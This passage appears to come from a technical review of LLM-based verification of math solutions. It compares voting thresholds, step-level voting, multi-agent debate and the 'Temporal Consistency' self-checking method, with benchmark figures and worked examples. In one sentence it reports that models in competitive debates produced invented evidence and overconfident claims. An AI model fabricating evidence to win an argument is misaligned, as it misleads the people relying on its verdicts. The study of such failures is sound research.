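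Some of those proofs may really have been wrong. The researchers reviewed by hand a sample of false rejections from a variant of the method that also checks a proof in ever smaller parts. Of 20 false rejections by GPT-5 mini, they judged that ten identified critical errors the graders had missed, six identified minor slips, and four were nonsense. They judged 18 of 20 by Qwen3-30B-A3B to be nonsense. The reviewers had designed the method, so they had a stake in the outcome. But Nie and colleagues found similar problems in *Hard2Verify*, where they relabelled five solutions from correct to faulty and had a human expert confirm the changes. When graders miss errors, the labels are especially likely to understate the accuracy of a rule that looks for rare objections.

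### Choosing the threshold

A mathematician looking for one valid proof among many machine-written attempts will want to keep nearly all the valid ones, and then to read as few bad ones as possible. Nie and colleagues turn this into a rule: fix the highest tolerable false-rejection rate, and maximise the detection rate within that limit. Let p now stand for the share of candidates that are valid, and let D and A be the detection and acceptance rates. The number of candidates an expert has to read for each valid one that gets through is

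1 + (1 − p) × (1 − D) / (p × A)

If one candidate in 20 is valid and the verifier from the first example checks each candidate once, the expert has to read 13 accepted candidates for each valid one. A majority vote over five checks raises this to 14. Rejecting a candidate when at least two of the five checks flag it lowers the number to about 7.5. Rejecting on any flag lowers it to 2.9, but also discards 23% of the valid solutions.

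The researchers tested these rules with deliberately modest verifiers, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini. Besides *Hard2Verify*, they used two sets of their own. Putnam100 combines 50 official solutions from the Putnam competition for undergraduates with 58 faulty ones by language models. FirstProof-Eval has 94 solutions to 20 research problems, 59 of them faulty. With 16 readings and a false-rejection limit of 5%, the detection rates were:

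| Verifier and rule | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, best threshold | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, all must reject | 19.7% | 33.3% | 29.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, any-flag | over the limit | nearly always over the limit | over the limit |
| GPT-5 mini, best threshold | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, all must reject | 34.6% | 50.9% | 32.3% |
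| GPT-5 mini, any-flag | over the limit | 82.9% | over the limit |

The any-flag rule does badly here but well in the test by Huang and colleagues because the criteria differ. A rule that catches almost every error but rejects a fifth of the correct proofs scores well on balanced F1, which their test uses, but fails the 5% limit on rejected correct proofs used here.

Combining readings helped on *Hard2Verify*. A single reading by gpt-oss-120b caught 54.4% of the faulty solutions and sometimes rejected correct ones. With 16 readings, it caught 60.9% at a threshold that rejected no correct solutions, so the gain did not come from rejecting more correct work.

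GPT-5 mini's result on the same set is close to that of the imaginary verifier with a blind half. The model's scores imply that it never rejected any of the 37 correct solutions, so the any-flag rule led to no false rejections. A single reading caught 66.3% of the faulty solutions, and 16 readings together caught 82.9%. If all the faulty solutions had been equally hard to catch, 16 readings would have caught nearly every one.

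Going beyond 16 readings brought little benefit. When Nie and colleagues raised the number for gpt-oss-120b to 64 at the 5% limit, its detection rate fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100, a difference of one solution, and stayed at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. These figures come from one fixed sequence of readings, so they differ slightly from the averages in the table. The team instead separates the search for possible errors from the judgement of whether each one is serious, which changes what the verifier reads rather than the number of readings.

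The researchers chose all these thresholds on the same solutions that they scored, an advantage a real user wouldn't have. They also tried a more realistic procedure on Putnam100. They ran gpt-oss-120b on 100 other correct solutions, ranked those by number of rejections, and set the threshold so that the actual false-rejection rate had at most a 10% chance of exceeding the target. For a target of 5%, a solution had to get more rejections than the second-highest of the 100. That solution already had 16 out of 16, so the verifier could not reject anything. For a target of 10%, the threshold was 15 rejections. The verifier then caught 17 of the 58 faulty solutions, or 29.3%, compared with an average of 45.5% when the researchers picked the threshold on the test set itself.

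The verifier therefore objected to at least two correct solutions in all 16 readings. It may have been objecting to skipped routine steps, which are common in official solutions. Whatever the reason, no method of counting its votes can distinguish these correct solutions from a faulty one that it also rejects every time.

### Voting on steps and on single claims

Verifiers can vote on each step of a solution as well as on the final verdict. *ScalePRM* uses both kinds of vote to produce training labels for verifiers without human annotators or known answers. The open model Qwen3-32B checks every solution 16 times. One version of the method takes the majority on the final verdict and keeps a randomly chosen check that agrees with it. The other takes the majority on each step and keeps a check that matches it on every step.

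To test the labels, the researchers annotated the 788 steps of 75 solutions without seeing the machine's labels. A single check matched their annotations on 76% of the steps and the step-by-step vote on 89%, so voting removed more than half of the disagreements. They then trained verifiers on each kind of label. On *ProcessBench*, the balanced F1 was 63.9 with labels from single checks, 66.6 with the vote on whole verdicts and 67.5 with the vote on steps. For verifiers that also write out their reasons, the scores were 59.8, 65.0 and 65.7.

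Most of the gain therefore came from using any vote, and voting step by step added less than a point. When a smaller verifier, Qwen2.5-14B, produced the labels, the step-by-step vote still raised the score from 61.8 to 65.1.

The researchers also tried a sequential method in which the model critiques its own first check and merges the critique into a revised one. Their methods gained between 1.9 and 5.9 points over a single check, and the sequential method must have gained 1.9, since the others all gained more. But it uses only three model calls, compared with 16 for a vote, so the test doesn't compare the two at equal compute.

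An agreement of 89% isn't directly comparable with a balanced F1. Agreement counts all steps together, so if most steps are correct, a vote could raise it a lot by removing false alarms, even if it caught no more errors.

*NCV* (node-wise consistency verification; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the division further by splitting each step into single claims, or nodes. It asks the model three times whether each claim is correct, given the problem and the claims that have already passed, and the model answers yes or no in at most four tokens each time. The method stops at the first claim that fails and returns the step it came from.

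With Qwen2.5-32B on *ProcessBench*, voting helped more on single claims than on whole solutions. Using three votes instead of one raised the balanced F1 from 45.2 to 48.3 on whole solutions and from 54.9 to 61.4 on single claims. The yes-or-no answers averaged 28 tokens per solution, compared with 1,619 for eight full readings. The 28 tokens can only cover what the model writes, since the text of a problem alone is often longer, and the method sends the problem and the earlier claims again with every question. The main results list a score of 69.0 for the yes-or-no version, but the ablation study gives that score for a version that reasons in writing about every claim. The cost analysis supports 61.4 for the yes-or-no version.

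Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to combine the three answers, a majority vote and a veto by any single "no". The choice matters more here than it does for whole solutions, because one failed claim is enough to reject everything. Suppose a correct solution has ten claims and each answer has a 1% chance of being a false "no". The veto rejects the solution 26% of the time, because all 30 answers have to be "yes". The majority vote, which fails a claim only when at least two of its three answers are "no", rejects the solution 0.3% of the time. But the majority vote is also less likely to catch a faulty claim. If each answer catches it 40% of the time, the veto catches it in 78% of cases and the majority vote in 35%.

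Dividing the work also made the verifier stricter. With eight votes on the whole solution, Qwen2.5-32B located 25.3% of the errors in one of the olympiad collections. With the new method it located 55.8%, but its acceptance rate fell from 95.9% to 69.3%. For Llama 3.3 70B the two effects cancelled out, and both methods averaged 58.0.

### Strictness or location

The difference between voting on steps and voting on whole solutions doesn't explain the conflicting results. Pandit and colleagues and *ScalePRM* both tested voting on steps, but only *ScalePRM* found a clear gain. Huang and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both tested voting on whole solutions, and their results also conflict.

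The verifier's strictness explains more. A majority vote sets the threshold at one half, which may be far from the best value. With false rejections limited to 10%, the calibrated threshold for gpt-oss-120b on Putnam100 was 15 rejections out of 16. On *Hard2Verify*, the any-flag rule stayed within the same limit in roughly half of the random draws, so the best threshold there was often a single rejection. The same model was too strict for a majority vote on Putnam100 and too lenient for one on *Hard2Verify*. Strictness therefore depends on the material as well as the model, and a threshold that works on one kind of proof may fail on another.

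A vote also tends to amplify a verifier's existing bias. In the test by Guo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B rejected nearly everything. It accepted 7.8% of the correct solutions to grade-school problems in a single check and 3.1% after a vote.

A change in a verifier's score after voting can come from the random sampling that voting requires rather than from the vote itself. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's balanced F1 fell from 36.8 with a single reading to 32.6 with a vote over eight, and its acceptance rate on grade-school problems fell from 66.3% to 33.2%. For the single reading, the model always chose its most likely next word, whereas the readings for the vote were sampled with some randomness. Voting would be unlikely to halve the acceptance rate if the random readings were as accurate as the single one, so the randomness itself probably made this small model worse.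 A fair test of voting compares it with a single reading sampled in the same way.

When verifiers return step numbers, a vote can accept a solution that most of them reject. The usual vote picks the most frequent number, with −1 (no error) as one of the candidates. If five verdicts are −1, −1, 2, 3 and 4, three verifiers reject the solution but disagree about where it goes wrong, so −1 wins and the solution passes. False alarms on a correct solution scatter across steps in the same way, which may be why voting raised Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate on *Hard2Verify* a lot but its exact-location rate only a little. A user who only needs to accept or reject should count all the rejections together before any vote on location.

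Votes can also agree on the wrong location for an error. Guo and colleagues give an example from a grade-school problem. Julia is out of plastic spoons and buys a package. Her husband buys her five more. She uses three to taste a stew, and later has 12 in total. The package must have held ten, since 10 + 5 − 3 = 12, but the solution under review gets five. Its step 0 restates the situation and notes that Julia had no spoons at first. The first error is in step 1, which adds 5 + 5 as if her own package had also held five.

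Two of three verifiers wrongly object to step 0. They think the problem never gives the initial number of spoons, but it says Julia had run out. The third verifier approves step 0 and places the error at step 1. All three correctly reject the solution, but the majority vote puts the error at the wrong step. The any-flag rule would also choose step 0, because it is the earliest step flagged.

The third verifier had explained why step 0 was fine and what was wrong with step 1. A vote uses only the number that verifier gave, and the other two never see its reasons.

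## Debate between verifiers

In a debate, each verifier reads what the others wrote before giving its final verdict. In the example of Julia's spoons, the two mistaken verifiers might then correct themselves, but the third might drop its correct verdict after reading their objection.

### The procedure

Du and colleagues introduced this kind of debate in 2023 as a way to answer questions. Several copies of ChatGPT answered the same question, read one another's answers, and answered again. Guo and colleagues adapted the method to checking solutions, using five verifiers that all ran on the same model:

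1. Each verifier reads the problem and the numbered solution alone, with the *ProcessBench* prompt, and returns a written review and a step number.
2. Each verifier then receives the other verifiers' reviews and returns a new verdict.

The usual version of the method decides the result by a majority vote over the models' last answers. No model has to defend an assigned position, unlike in the other well-known kind of debate, where two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge.

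The second-round prompt combines the *ProcessBench* instructions with wording by Du and colleagues. It labels each review "One agent solution" and instructs the verifier to use the reviews as additional information, "analyze this solution" and give the earliest error. Du and colleagues wrote for models that were solving problems, so another model's answer was a solution. In the checking task, "solution" already means the text under review, and a weak model could lose track of which text to check. The added wording also includes no warning that the other reviews may be wrong.

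A debate of this size takes ten responses per solution, and the five second-round prompts are long because they contain the earlier reviews.

### Amy's history test

Guo and colleagues illustrate the danger of debate with an example in which three verifiers check a solution to a grade-school problem. On a history test, Amy gets 80% of 10 multiple-choice questions, 90% of 20 true-or-false questions and 60% of 5 long-answer questions right. The long-answer questions are worth five points each and the others one point each. The solution correctly calculates 8 points, then 18 points, then 5 × 0.60 × 5 = 15 points in step 3, for a total of 41.

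In the first round, the first verifier finds no errors and returns −1. The second also returns −1 but calls the calculation in step 3 unconventional. The third returns 3. It describes the result as right but says that the solution should have multiplied 5 × 5 × 0.60 and that the solution's order could mislead a reader.

This complaint is unfounded because the order of the factors doesn't change a product. The solution's order is also arguably more natural, since 5 × 0.60 gives three correct answers, each worth five points.

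After the verifiers read one another's reviews, the first keeps its −1 and the third keeps its 3. The second now agrees that step 3 could be misleading and changes its verdict to 3. A vote would have accepted the solution two to one before the debate, but rejects it two to one afterward.

The second verifier left the majority when it changed its verdict, so it wasn't giving in to majority pressure. It had already noted something odd about step 3, and the third verifier gave it a reason to count that oddity as an error. The *ProcessBench* prompt may have made this easier, because it calls for the earliest error without specifying how serious an error has to be.

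### Whether the longer argument wins

Guo and colleagues believe that the case reflects a general weakness. They argue that the wrong side of a debate sounds more convincing because flawed reasoning tends to come with longer justifications that look logical, while correct reasoning comes with short ones. They support this with the example about Amy but don't report the lengths of right and wrong reviews, or how often verifiers moved towards the longer one.

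In the example, the mistaken objection is indeed more than twice as long as either approval. But it may be longer because it is an objection, not because it is wrong, since a verifier that reports an error has to explain it. Mistaken verdicts would then tend to be longer on correct solutions, where they are objections, and shorter on faulty solutions, where they are often approvals.

If longer reasons win, debate should mainly make verifiers stricter, so that they find more errors but also reject more correct solutions. On the competition problems in *ProcessBench*, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were indeed stricter after debate than with a vote. But DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, became more lenient, so length alone can't explain the effect of debate.

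A better test would compare right and wrong reasons of equal length. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for question-answering models in *When Debate Helps*. They took correct and incorrect explanations from earlier debates, removed every mention of the answers, and paired explanations of the same length. Then they gave a model one explanation at a time and measured how strongly it preferred the right answer to another answer, using the difference between their log probabilities.

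The preference was stronger after the correct explanation for both models tested, on both sets of questions. The difference ranged from 2.0 to 5.5, and even 2.0 multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by more than seven. These models responded to the content of an argument and not just its length. The test does not show what happens when the wrong explanation is also the longer one, the case that worries Guo and colleagues.

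### How debate could beat a vote

The main argument for debate is that one verifier may point out an error that the others missed. If one verifier names a missing case, for example, the others only have to check whether it is really missing, rather than search the whole proof again.

Nie and colleagues found some evidence that judging a specific proposed error is easier than judging a whole solution. They tested gpt-oss-120b on both tasks, using solutions to research problems and errors that a model had proposed in them. They measured how well its scores separated good items from bad ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures describe different sets of items and another AI model decided which proposed errors were real.

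Debate can only beat a vote if it rescues more cases than it spoils. Zhao and colleagues write this as an equation for answers, which works equally well for verdicts:

gain over voting = H × R + N × I − V × L

- H is the share of cases in which at least one verifier starts with the right verdict but the vote goes wrong, and R is the fraction of these that debate puts right.
- N is the share in which no verifier starts with the right verdict, and I is the fraction of these that debate still gets right.
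- V is the share that the vote gets right, and L is the fraction of these that debate spoils.

Suppose a majority vote among verifiers is right on 70 of 100 solutions, a minority is right on another 20, and no verifier is right on the last 10. If debate corrects the verdict on 30% of the 20 and 10% of the 10 but overturns 5% of the 70 correct verdicts, the net gain is 6 + 1 − 3.5 = 3.5 correct verdicts. If it overturns 10% of the 70, the gain is zero. Because the vote is usually right, even a low rate of overturning correct verdicts can cancel a much higher rate of correcting wrong ones.

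### Tests on answering questions

Most studies of debate test whether models answer questions correctly, not whether they find errors in someone else's solution. Voting may work less well for finding errors. Models that get a math problem wrong often give different wrong answers, so a right answer can win a vote with modest support. Verifiers that miss an error all return the same verdict, −1, so they easily outvote the one that found it. Debate could therefore have more room to improve on voting in checking than in answering, and results from question answering apply only loosely to checking.

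The results of an early test were unfavorable to debate. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated Du and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, using all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K instead of 100. Three copies of the model answered each problem and then debated for two rounds. A single answer without debate was right 76.7% of the time.

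| Responses per problem | Majority vote | Debate among three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round of debate) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds of debate) |

With three copies of the model in each method, debate was slightly better than voting. But debate used six or nine responses, and voting over the same number of responses was clearly better than debate. Even that comparison favours debate, because each debating model also has to process the others' answers, which a count of responses leaves out. Guo and colleagues also gave voting and debate the same number of verifiers, so their debate used ten responses and their vote used five.

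Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, got a similar result on GSM8K with newer small models. Repeated answers from Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 90.4%, 91.4% and 90.8% with 4, 8 and 16 model calls. Debates between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.0%, 87.8% and 87.8%, which was also below Llama 3.1 8B's scores alone.

Debate did better than voting in the test by Zhao and colleagues, though not consistently in mathematics. They compared a vote over 20 answers with a debate among four copies of the same model, on a matched budget. Debate raised the average score across eight question sets from 71.6% to 74.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 58.2% to 60.1% for OLMo-3-7B. On the competition problems of MATH500, however, it lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 92.3% to 91.7% and OLMo-3-7B's from 88.3% to 85.3%. Most of Qwen3-4B's average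 gain came from one set of 60 questions about morals, where its score rose from 30% to 50%.

They also tracked minority answers over the rounds. In one group of four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B, at least one copy had the right answer to 84.0% of 300 general-knowledge questions before the debate, but to only 76.3% after five rounds. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 72.3% to 76.3% over the same rounds, so the debate spread some correct minority answers and eliminated others. By the end, the majority was right whenever any copy was, so another vote could not recover any more right answers.

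After a debate, a majority vote can still reject the right answer. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. The models still disagreed two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of these, about a quarter. Siding with it in only those 175 cases would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

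It is difficult to know when to overrule the majority. He and colleagues had another language model read the debates and decide, but its decisions reduced accuracy. They suggest that this model shared the debaters' blind spots. A small statistical classifier did better, with about four helpful reversals for every harmful one. Its inputs included whether the minority kept its position and whether it brought new arguments. But the classifier needed training on debates with known answers, and eight of its 22 inputs came from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments.

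Differences between the debaters seem to matter as well. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, asked pairs of models to debate competition problems for five rounds and sampled several answers from each model in every round. They then split the uncertainty in the pooled answers into two parts:

entropy of the pooled answers = disagreement between models + average entropy within each model

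Entropy measures how widely answers are spread. If one model always answers 12 and the other always answers 15, the pooled answers have one bit of entropy, all of it from disagreement between the models. If both models switch at random between 12 and 15, the entropy is still one bit, but it all comes from instability within each model. Exchanging reasons could resolve the disagreement in the first case, but in the second the models have no stable difference to resolve.

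Disagreement generally fell during the debates, whether or not the models were converging on the right answer. Accuracy improved most when the models disagreed at the start and each gave steady answers as the debate went on. Qiao and colleagues also cite work by Choi and colleagues, who left out the final vote and found that copies of a single model often got no better over the rounds, and sometimes got worse. Guo and colleagues also used five copies of a single model as verifiers in their test, so the debate may have included little useful disagreement.

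### Tests on finding errors

Chen and colleagues' main experiments come closer to the verifier's task. Pairs of models decided whether a response by GPT-4 contained a mistake. GPT-4 had written math problems to meet given requirements, checked claims against evidence, or judged whether questions were answerable. The verdict applied to the whole response, so the experiments didn't test whether the models could locate the first wrong step.

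A debate between the two models had plenty of room to improve on the better one. A perfect judge that picked the right verdict whenever either model had it would have made between 18% and 77% fewer errors than the better model alone.

The researchers compared three kinds of debate. In the consensus version, which follows Du and colleagues, the models read each other's reasons and revise their verdicts. In the competitive version, each model defends an assigned verdict before a judge. In their own version, the researchers tell the models to cooperate. Each must support its claims with exact quotations, look for weaknesses in its own case, and accept the other's good points before a judge decides. The two models debate only if they disagree at the start.

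They scored the verdicts with F2, which combines precision with the detection rate and gives more weight to detection:

| Pair of models | Better model alone | Vote | Consensus | Cooperative | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 86.3 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 70.1 | 75.0 | 79.2 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 82.2 | 63.6 |
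| GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 | 57.0 |

Consensus debate beat the vote for four of the five pairs and tied for the fifth. But it beat the better model alone only for the first pair, whose members were about equally good. When one model was weaker, the stronger one often gave up a correct verdict to reach agreement. When the models initially disagreed, which one was right had little effect on the outcome.

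This is better evidence against debate than the example about Amy. It also suggests that agreement was more of a problem than long or persuasive reasoning, because the models in the consensus debates often repeated each other's arguments almost word for word instead of checking them. Invented evidence and overconfident claims were typical of the competitive debates, where the instructions encouraged each model to persuade.

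For every pair of models, the cooperative version scored highest among the methods that combined them. It also scored higher than repeated answers from either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B when token use was matched. Voting over more answers from both models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls.

However, a verifier can get a high F2 score by rejecting too much. If half the responses are faulty, a verifier that rejects every response has a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F2 of 83.3. Only three scores in the table are higher. For GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B on the questions about answerability, the published scores imply that cooperative debate raised the detection rate from about 75% under voting to 90%, while precision rose only from 64% to 65%. A verifier that rejected responses at random would also keep the same precision however many it rejected.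 Some of the gain may therefore come from greater strictness, but working out how much would require an acceptance rate.

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that cooperative debate ranks first, consensus debate second and competitive debate last. They treat debate as a game and compare its equilibria, the outcomes in which neither model could do better by changing only its own strategy. But they judge competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and the other two by their best, so the ranking follows partly from their definitions.

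Nie and colleagues provide the only one of these newer results on mathematical proofs. They used debate as a verifier on *Hard2Verify*, with gpt-oss-120b as the model, and chose the rejection threshold in the same way as for voting:

| Method | Detection rate, no false rejections | Detection rate, at most 5% false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 16 plain checks | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Debate | 71.2% | 78.8% |

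Debate caught about ten percentage points more of the faulty solutions under both limits on false rejections. The limits were the same for each method, so this gain, unlike a higher F2, can't come from rejecting more correct work.

It is unclear whether debate had the same budget, because the cost analysis in the appendix compares voting with the researchers' own method but leaves out debate. If each debate used many more tokens than 16 plain checks, part of its advantage could come from the extra computation. Extra plain checks might not have helped much, since going from 16 to 64 brought little or no gain on the other two test sets, but the researchers don't report that comparison for *Hard2Verify*.

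The researchers may also have run the debates on only a subset of the solutions. The full test set has 163 faulty solutions after relabelling, but the two debate figures match 37 and 41 out of 52, and the two figures for debate combined with the researchers' own method, 80.8% and 84.6%, match 42 and 44 out of 52. These matches suggest a subset but do not prove it. If the researchers did use one, the advantage over voting would be about five solutions, and the subset might have been easier or harder than the full set.

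In that combined method, debaters looked for errors in smaller parts of each solution before the separate check for serious errors. The third verifier's complaint about Amy's score could have counted against the solution only if it passed such a check.

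## Successive self-checking, step by step

In the debate over Amy's test score, the second verifier dropped a correct verdict after reading the third verifier's objection. Verifiers can't sway each other this way in successive self-checking, because each one rereads only its own last review before answering again. Guo and colleagues run several such verifiers side by side and stop once their most common verdict has settled. They expect a model to keep a correct verdict more often than a wrong one.

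### The algorithm

Guo and colleagues call their method Temporal Consistency. The user sets three numbers: K, the number of verifiers; q, the number of rounds over which the verdict has to hold; and T, the maximum number of rounds. They use K = 5, q = 3 and T = 10.

In round 1, each verifier i reads the problem P and the solution S alone, using the *ProcessBench* prompt. It returns a verdict v(i, 1) and a written review r(i, 1), as it would before a vote or a debate.

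In every later round t, the verifier receives the problem and the solution again, together with its own last verdict and review:

v(i, t), r(i, t) = verifier(P, S, self-check prompt, v(i, t − 1), r(i, t − 1))

After the first round, a verifier sees what it wrote in the previous round but nothing older. In round 5, for example, it no longer sees what it wrote in round 1.

After each round, a program finds the most frequent verdict, m(t), and the share of verifiers that returned it:

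p(t) = number of verifiers with v(i, t) = m(t) / K

From round q onwards, the program checks two conditions and stops as soon as both hold:

- **Stable majority:** m(t − q + 1) = … = m(t)
- **Growing consensus:** p(t − q + 1) ≤ … ≤ p(t)

The second name is a little misleading, since the share may also stay the same. When the process stops, it returns m(t). If it reaches round T first, it returns m(T), even if the majority changed in that round. A user therefore can't tell from the step number alone whether the verdict settled, and has to record why the process stopped to find out.

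With these settings, checking one solution takes 15 to 50 model calls, compared with five for the vote and ten for the debate in the same study. The later prompts are also longer than the first, though each contains only one earlier review, while a debate prompt contains four.

The method needs some randomness. All five verifiers are copies of one model with the same first prompt, so they differ only because the model samples its words partly at random. If it always chose the most likely next word, all five would write the same review in every round, and the share would always be 1. Guo and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0.7 in the first round. In later rounds they raised it to 1 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which makes exact repetition less likely, and left it at 0.7 for open models.

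### The prompt for later rounds

The self-check prompt gives the model the role of second checker and attributes the earlier review to a "first verifier" who "may have made mistakes", without disclosing that the review is the model's own. The instructions are to check each paragraph as if solving the problem from scratch, and not to hesitate to disagree. The model may return −1 only if the solution is correct throughout.

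"Self-checking" is therefore a loose description. The copies have no memory beyond the text in their prompts, so swapping two verifiers' reviews before a round would not change how the method works. The method depends on each prompt containing a single review.

Two of the instructions conflict. The model is asked to re-solve the problem from scratch, but the output format requires it to go through the solution "based on the first agent's verification" and judge each paragraph by the first verifier's reasons. A model that follows the format closely may assess the review instead of the solution. If the review missed an error, nothing in it will point the model to that error.

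The verifiers are also told to look for any error, "no matter how minor", so one of them could keep the complaint about the order of the factors in Amy's score. The six models for which Guo and colleagues report acceptance rates still all accepted more correct solutions than they did in a single reading, on every test set, even though such an instruction might be expected to make them reject more. The vote among five verifiers may explain some of the increase. The researchers report results for only one wording, so it's hard to say what the warnings contribute.

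A verifier's score can depend heavily on its prompt in a first reading. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, found that changing a few words in the instructions could move a verifier's F1 score by three to four points. Changing the required output had a much larger effect. On one of the olympiad collections in *ProcessBench*, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 36.6 when it had to label every step, 55.5 when it had to answer yes or no about the whole solution, and 69.0 when it had to look for the first wrong step before answering yes or no. These scores are evidently not the balanced F1, since random guessing scored 32.7 on the same collection. A new prompt in round 2 could therefore change the verdicts even if the model learned nothing from its earlier review.

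### Three traces

Suppose five verifiers check the solution about cos 568°, whose first error is in step 2. In this invented run, the process stops as early as it can:

| Round | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 | Verifier 4 | Verifier 5 | Majority | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |

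The majority is step 2 in all three rounds, and its share never falls. The process returns 2 after 15 calls.

Verifier 3 changed its verdict twice in this run, and verifier 4 changed once. These changes didn't delay the result, because the stopping rule tracks the majority regardless of which verifiers are in it. In principle, a majority can look stable while most of the verifiers move in and out of it. Measuring how consistently individual verifiers keep their verdicts therefore requires counting their changes separately.

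Suppose the majority is again step 2 in every round, but the shares are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. After round 3, the first condition holds but the second fails because the share fell from 0.8 to 0.6, so the process continues. The last three rounds still include that fall after round 4, so the process can stop after round 5 at the earliest, or 25 calls, and only if the share doesn't fall again. If the fourth verifier hadn't joined the majority in round 2, the shares would have been 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the process would have stopped after 15 calls with the same verdict. If the shares kept alternating between 0.6 and 0.8, the process would run to the limit of 50 calls, even though the majority never changed.

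In the third run, all five verifiers accept the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and return −1. In rounds 2 and 3, they read their own approving reviews, find no errors, and return −1 again. The shares are 1, 1 and 1, so the process stops after 15 calls and passes a faulty solution. A correct solution that all five verifiers rightly approve produces the same record. Raising q would only add rounds with the same verdict, unless a later check found the error.

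### Isolation or exchange

Guo and colleagues keep the verifiers apart because a persuasive but mistaken argument could otherwise spread from one to the others. Isolation also makes agreement easier to interpret. After a debate, four verifiers may agree because three of them copied the fourth's argument. Isolated verifiers can't copy one another, but they can still make the same mistake, especially if they all run on the same model.

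The drawback is that verifiers can't learn from each other's good arguments either. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, three verifiers check a solution whose first error is in step 1. At first only one of them identifies that step, but after self-checking all three do. The other two had to find it without seeing the correct review. When an error is easy to overlook, a verifier may be unable to do this, whereas in a debate another verifier could have pointed it out.

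An isolated verifier also gets no new information between rounds. It sees only the same problem, the same solution and a review it could have written itself. Guo and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which language models often struggled to correct errors without outside feedback. Their method relies on a fresh attempt, a prompt that invites disagreement, and a vote at the end, without adding such feedback.

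A mixed design could have the verifiers recheck their own verdicts until these stop changing, then exchange reasons only if they still disagree. This would keep early mistakes from spreading and let a lone correct verifier explain its objection, but it would also bring back the risk that the others persuade it to change a correct verdict.

### How strict the stopping rule is

Guo and colleagues introduced the stopping rule to save calls, because most verifiers settle within a few rounds and further checks would be redundant. Raising q makes an accidental run of agreement less likely, but each additional round requires at least K more calls. Raising T affects only the cases that haven't settled.

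The condition on the shares can keep the process running even when the majority verdict stays the same. If each verifier named step 2 with a probability of 80% in each round and otherwise returned −1, regardless of its earlier verdicts, step 2 would be the majority in all of the first three rounds about 84% of the time. But the process would stop on step 2 after round 3 only about 33% of the time, because the share would often fall by chance. With q = 2, it would stop on step 2 after round 2 about 60% of the time. Real verifiers read their last verdict and probably change it less often, so these figures likely overstate how long the process runs.

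The rule tests whether the share falls, but sets no minimum. The process continues if the shares are 1, 1 and 0.8, although nearly all the verifiers agree, and stops if they are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. It could therefore accept a solution that three of the five verifiers reject in every round, if those three never agree on a step. Counting all the rejections together, as in a single vote, would prevent this, and so would requiring a share of at least 0.6.

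Ties need a rule as well. If two verifiers return −1, two return 3 and one returns 4, the majority formula doesn't determine whether to choose −1 or 3. A program that breaks ties at random might switch between them from round to round and never meet the first condition. A program that always takes the lowest number would choose −1, so it would be biased towards accepting solutions.

### Rechecking within the same reasoning

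A verifier can also recheck its work without starting a new response. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with ThinkPRM, a group of verifiers that write out long reasoning before giving a score. They trained the models on 1,000 reviews by QwQ-32B-Preview, keeping only reviews whose judgements matched the human labels in PRM800K.

To make the model check again, a program adds a short phrase to the end of the model's review, and the model continues from there. The phrases are "Let me double check" in round 2, "Let's verify again" in round 3 and "Did I miss something?" in round 4. The phrase changes each round because the model tended to repeat its previous round when it saw the same phrase again.

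Guo and colleagues use the same prompt in every round after the first. Each round starts a new response, so the model sees its last review but not its earlier prompts. It could still copy that review. If it does, three matching verdicts involve much less checking than three separate reviews would.

Khalifa and colleagues also compared rechecking with independent reviews. In one version, ThinkPRM reviewed each solution two or four times independently, and the researchers averaged the scores. In the other, it revised a single review over two or four rounds. Both versions had the same token budget, and the researchers used the scores to choose among solutions by Qwen2.5-14B. Neither version was clearly better overall, but independent reviews did slightly better in some cases, especially when there were more solutions to choose from.

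This is useful evidence about how to allocate a fixed budget, but it doesn't settle the question for Temporal Consistency. A verifier can give the best of eight solutions the highest score without locating the error in any of the others. The test also treated fresh readings and rechecks as alternatives, while Temporal Consistency combines them, with five independent first readings each followed by its own series of rechecks.

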